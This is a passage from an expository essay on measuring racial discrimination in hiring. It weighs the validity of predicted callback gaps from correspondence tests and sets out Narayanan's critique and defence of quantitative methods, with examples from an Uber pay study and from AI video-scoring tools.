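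To establish predictive validity, researchers would need to show that the network predicts a different kind of outcome from the results of new correspondence tests. They might check, for example, whether employers with large predicted gaps later face more successful discrimination complaints, allowing for the many victims who never complain. If every test used names that employers associate with poverty, a network could predict new results perfectly and still measure a mixture of race and class. Predicting new results would also leave open the Heckman–Siegelman objection that differences in hidden productivity can create or conceal a gap.

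Assessing hypothesis validity can become circular. Suppose developers believe that subjective hiring increases discrimination, and they design the network to predict larger gaps for more subjective jobs. If the network's predictions then show that pattern, the predictions do not support the developers' belief.

Consequential validity could change once employers know about the measure. Suppose a company calls back 25 percent of White applicants and 23 percent of Black applicants, and a regulator starts ranking companies by their contact gaps. The company could then call back 25 percent of each group and reject the extra Black applicants after a short interview. Its contact gap would disappear, but it would hire the same people as before.

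A predicted contact gap therefore has better support as a measure of employers' first responses than of discrimination in general. Calling it a "discrimination score" would encourage people to use it as a general measure.

### Narayanan's case against the numbers

Narayanan argues more broadly that quantitative methods, as researchers now use them, mostly justify the status quo and do more harm than good.

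Narayanan criticises the usual starting assumption, or null hypothesis, that there is no discrimination. About 1 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives are Black, compared with about 7 percent of those companies' workforce. Researchers generally treat this as no evidence of discrimination until someone rules out other explanations. Narayanan suggests that they could instead assume discrimination and ask sceptics to prove otherwise. American courts already do something similar in some cases, when they require an employer to justify a practice that caused a disparity.

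Empirical Bayes is a compromise that starts from what other employers do. If a large company had a measured gap of zero, a significance test would find no evidence of discrimination, but the simple shrinkage formula for the large American employers would give an estimate of about 1.5 points in favour of White applicants. This method drops the presumption of innocence, so it is better suited to deciding where to test next than to deciding whether to impose a fine.

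Narayanan also argues that small biases can accumulate into large disparities without being large enough to detect. Suppose it takes 20 years of good reviews to become chief executive, with four reviews a year, and White employees have a 2.5 percent advantage in each. Compounded over 80 reviews, that advantage becomes

1.025⁸⁰ ≈ 7.2

which is enough to reduce a group from 7 percent of the workforce to 1 percent of chief executives. The calculation assumes that each review multiplies a person's chance of reaching the top by the same factor, which does not follow from a slightly higher score. But it does show why a small gap can matter. Narayanan estimates that detecting such a bias would take tens of thousands of reviews. That is difficult but possible, as Kline and colleagues showed when they detected a 2.1-point gap with 83,000 applications.

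Narayanan also criticizes researchers for explaining discrimination away by controlling for its effects. His main example is a study of Uber, co-written by several people who worked for the company. The study found that women drivers earned 7 percent less per hour than men and attributed the whole gap to location, experience and driving speed. Narayanan replies that women may avoid some areas because they are unsafe, and may have less experience because harassment makes them quit. The study mentioned that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform but did not investigate why. Narayanan's explanations are plausible, but he offers no data to confirm them.

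Correspondence tests can have the same fault. If both applicants have the same address, the test can't detect an employer who rejects people from Black neighbourhoods. Researchers could also vary the address at random and report its effect separately from that of the name.

Narayanan says that inequality and discrimination can't be separated. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) similarly argues that the usual method of isolating the part of a racial inequality due to discrimination rests on faulty logic. This criticism applies most strongly to studies that try to divide a disparity in wages or arrests into fair and unfair parts, which a correspondence test does not try to do.

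The last of these criticisms is about what happens when officials adopt a measure. Some companies sell software that scores job candidates from short videos, and in one experiment, adding a bookshelf to the background substantially changed the scores. In Narayanan's experience, regulators mainly ask whether such tools select candidates from different groups at different rates. A vendor can easily equalise these rates even if its program works little better than chance, and candidates will still lose jobs for arbitrary reasons.

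Narayanan still wants to keep measuring discrimination, partly because policymakers take numbers more seriously than other evidence. If critics stopped producing figures, the only ones left would come from companies and less careful researchers. Few of the faults are inherent in quantitative work, and measurement can also help find remedies. In New York, researchers found that many people missed court because the summons form was confusing. Redesigning the form and sending text reminders greatly reduced the number who failed to appear.

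Measurement can also expose discrimination that employers could otherwise deny. Lakisha does not know that Emily applied, and an employer can nearly always find a reason for rejecting one person. It is much harder to explain why thousands of applications did worse under Black names when a computer assigned the names at random. This argument holds even if the contact gap does not capture everything people mean by discrimination, as long as the researchers assigned the names properly and the gap is too large to be due to chance.
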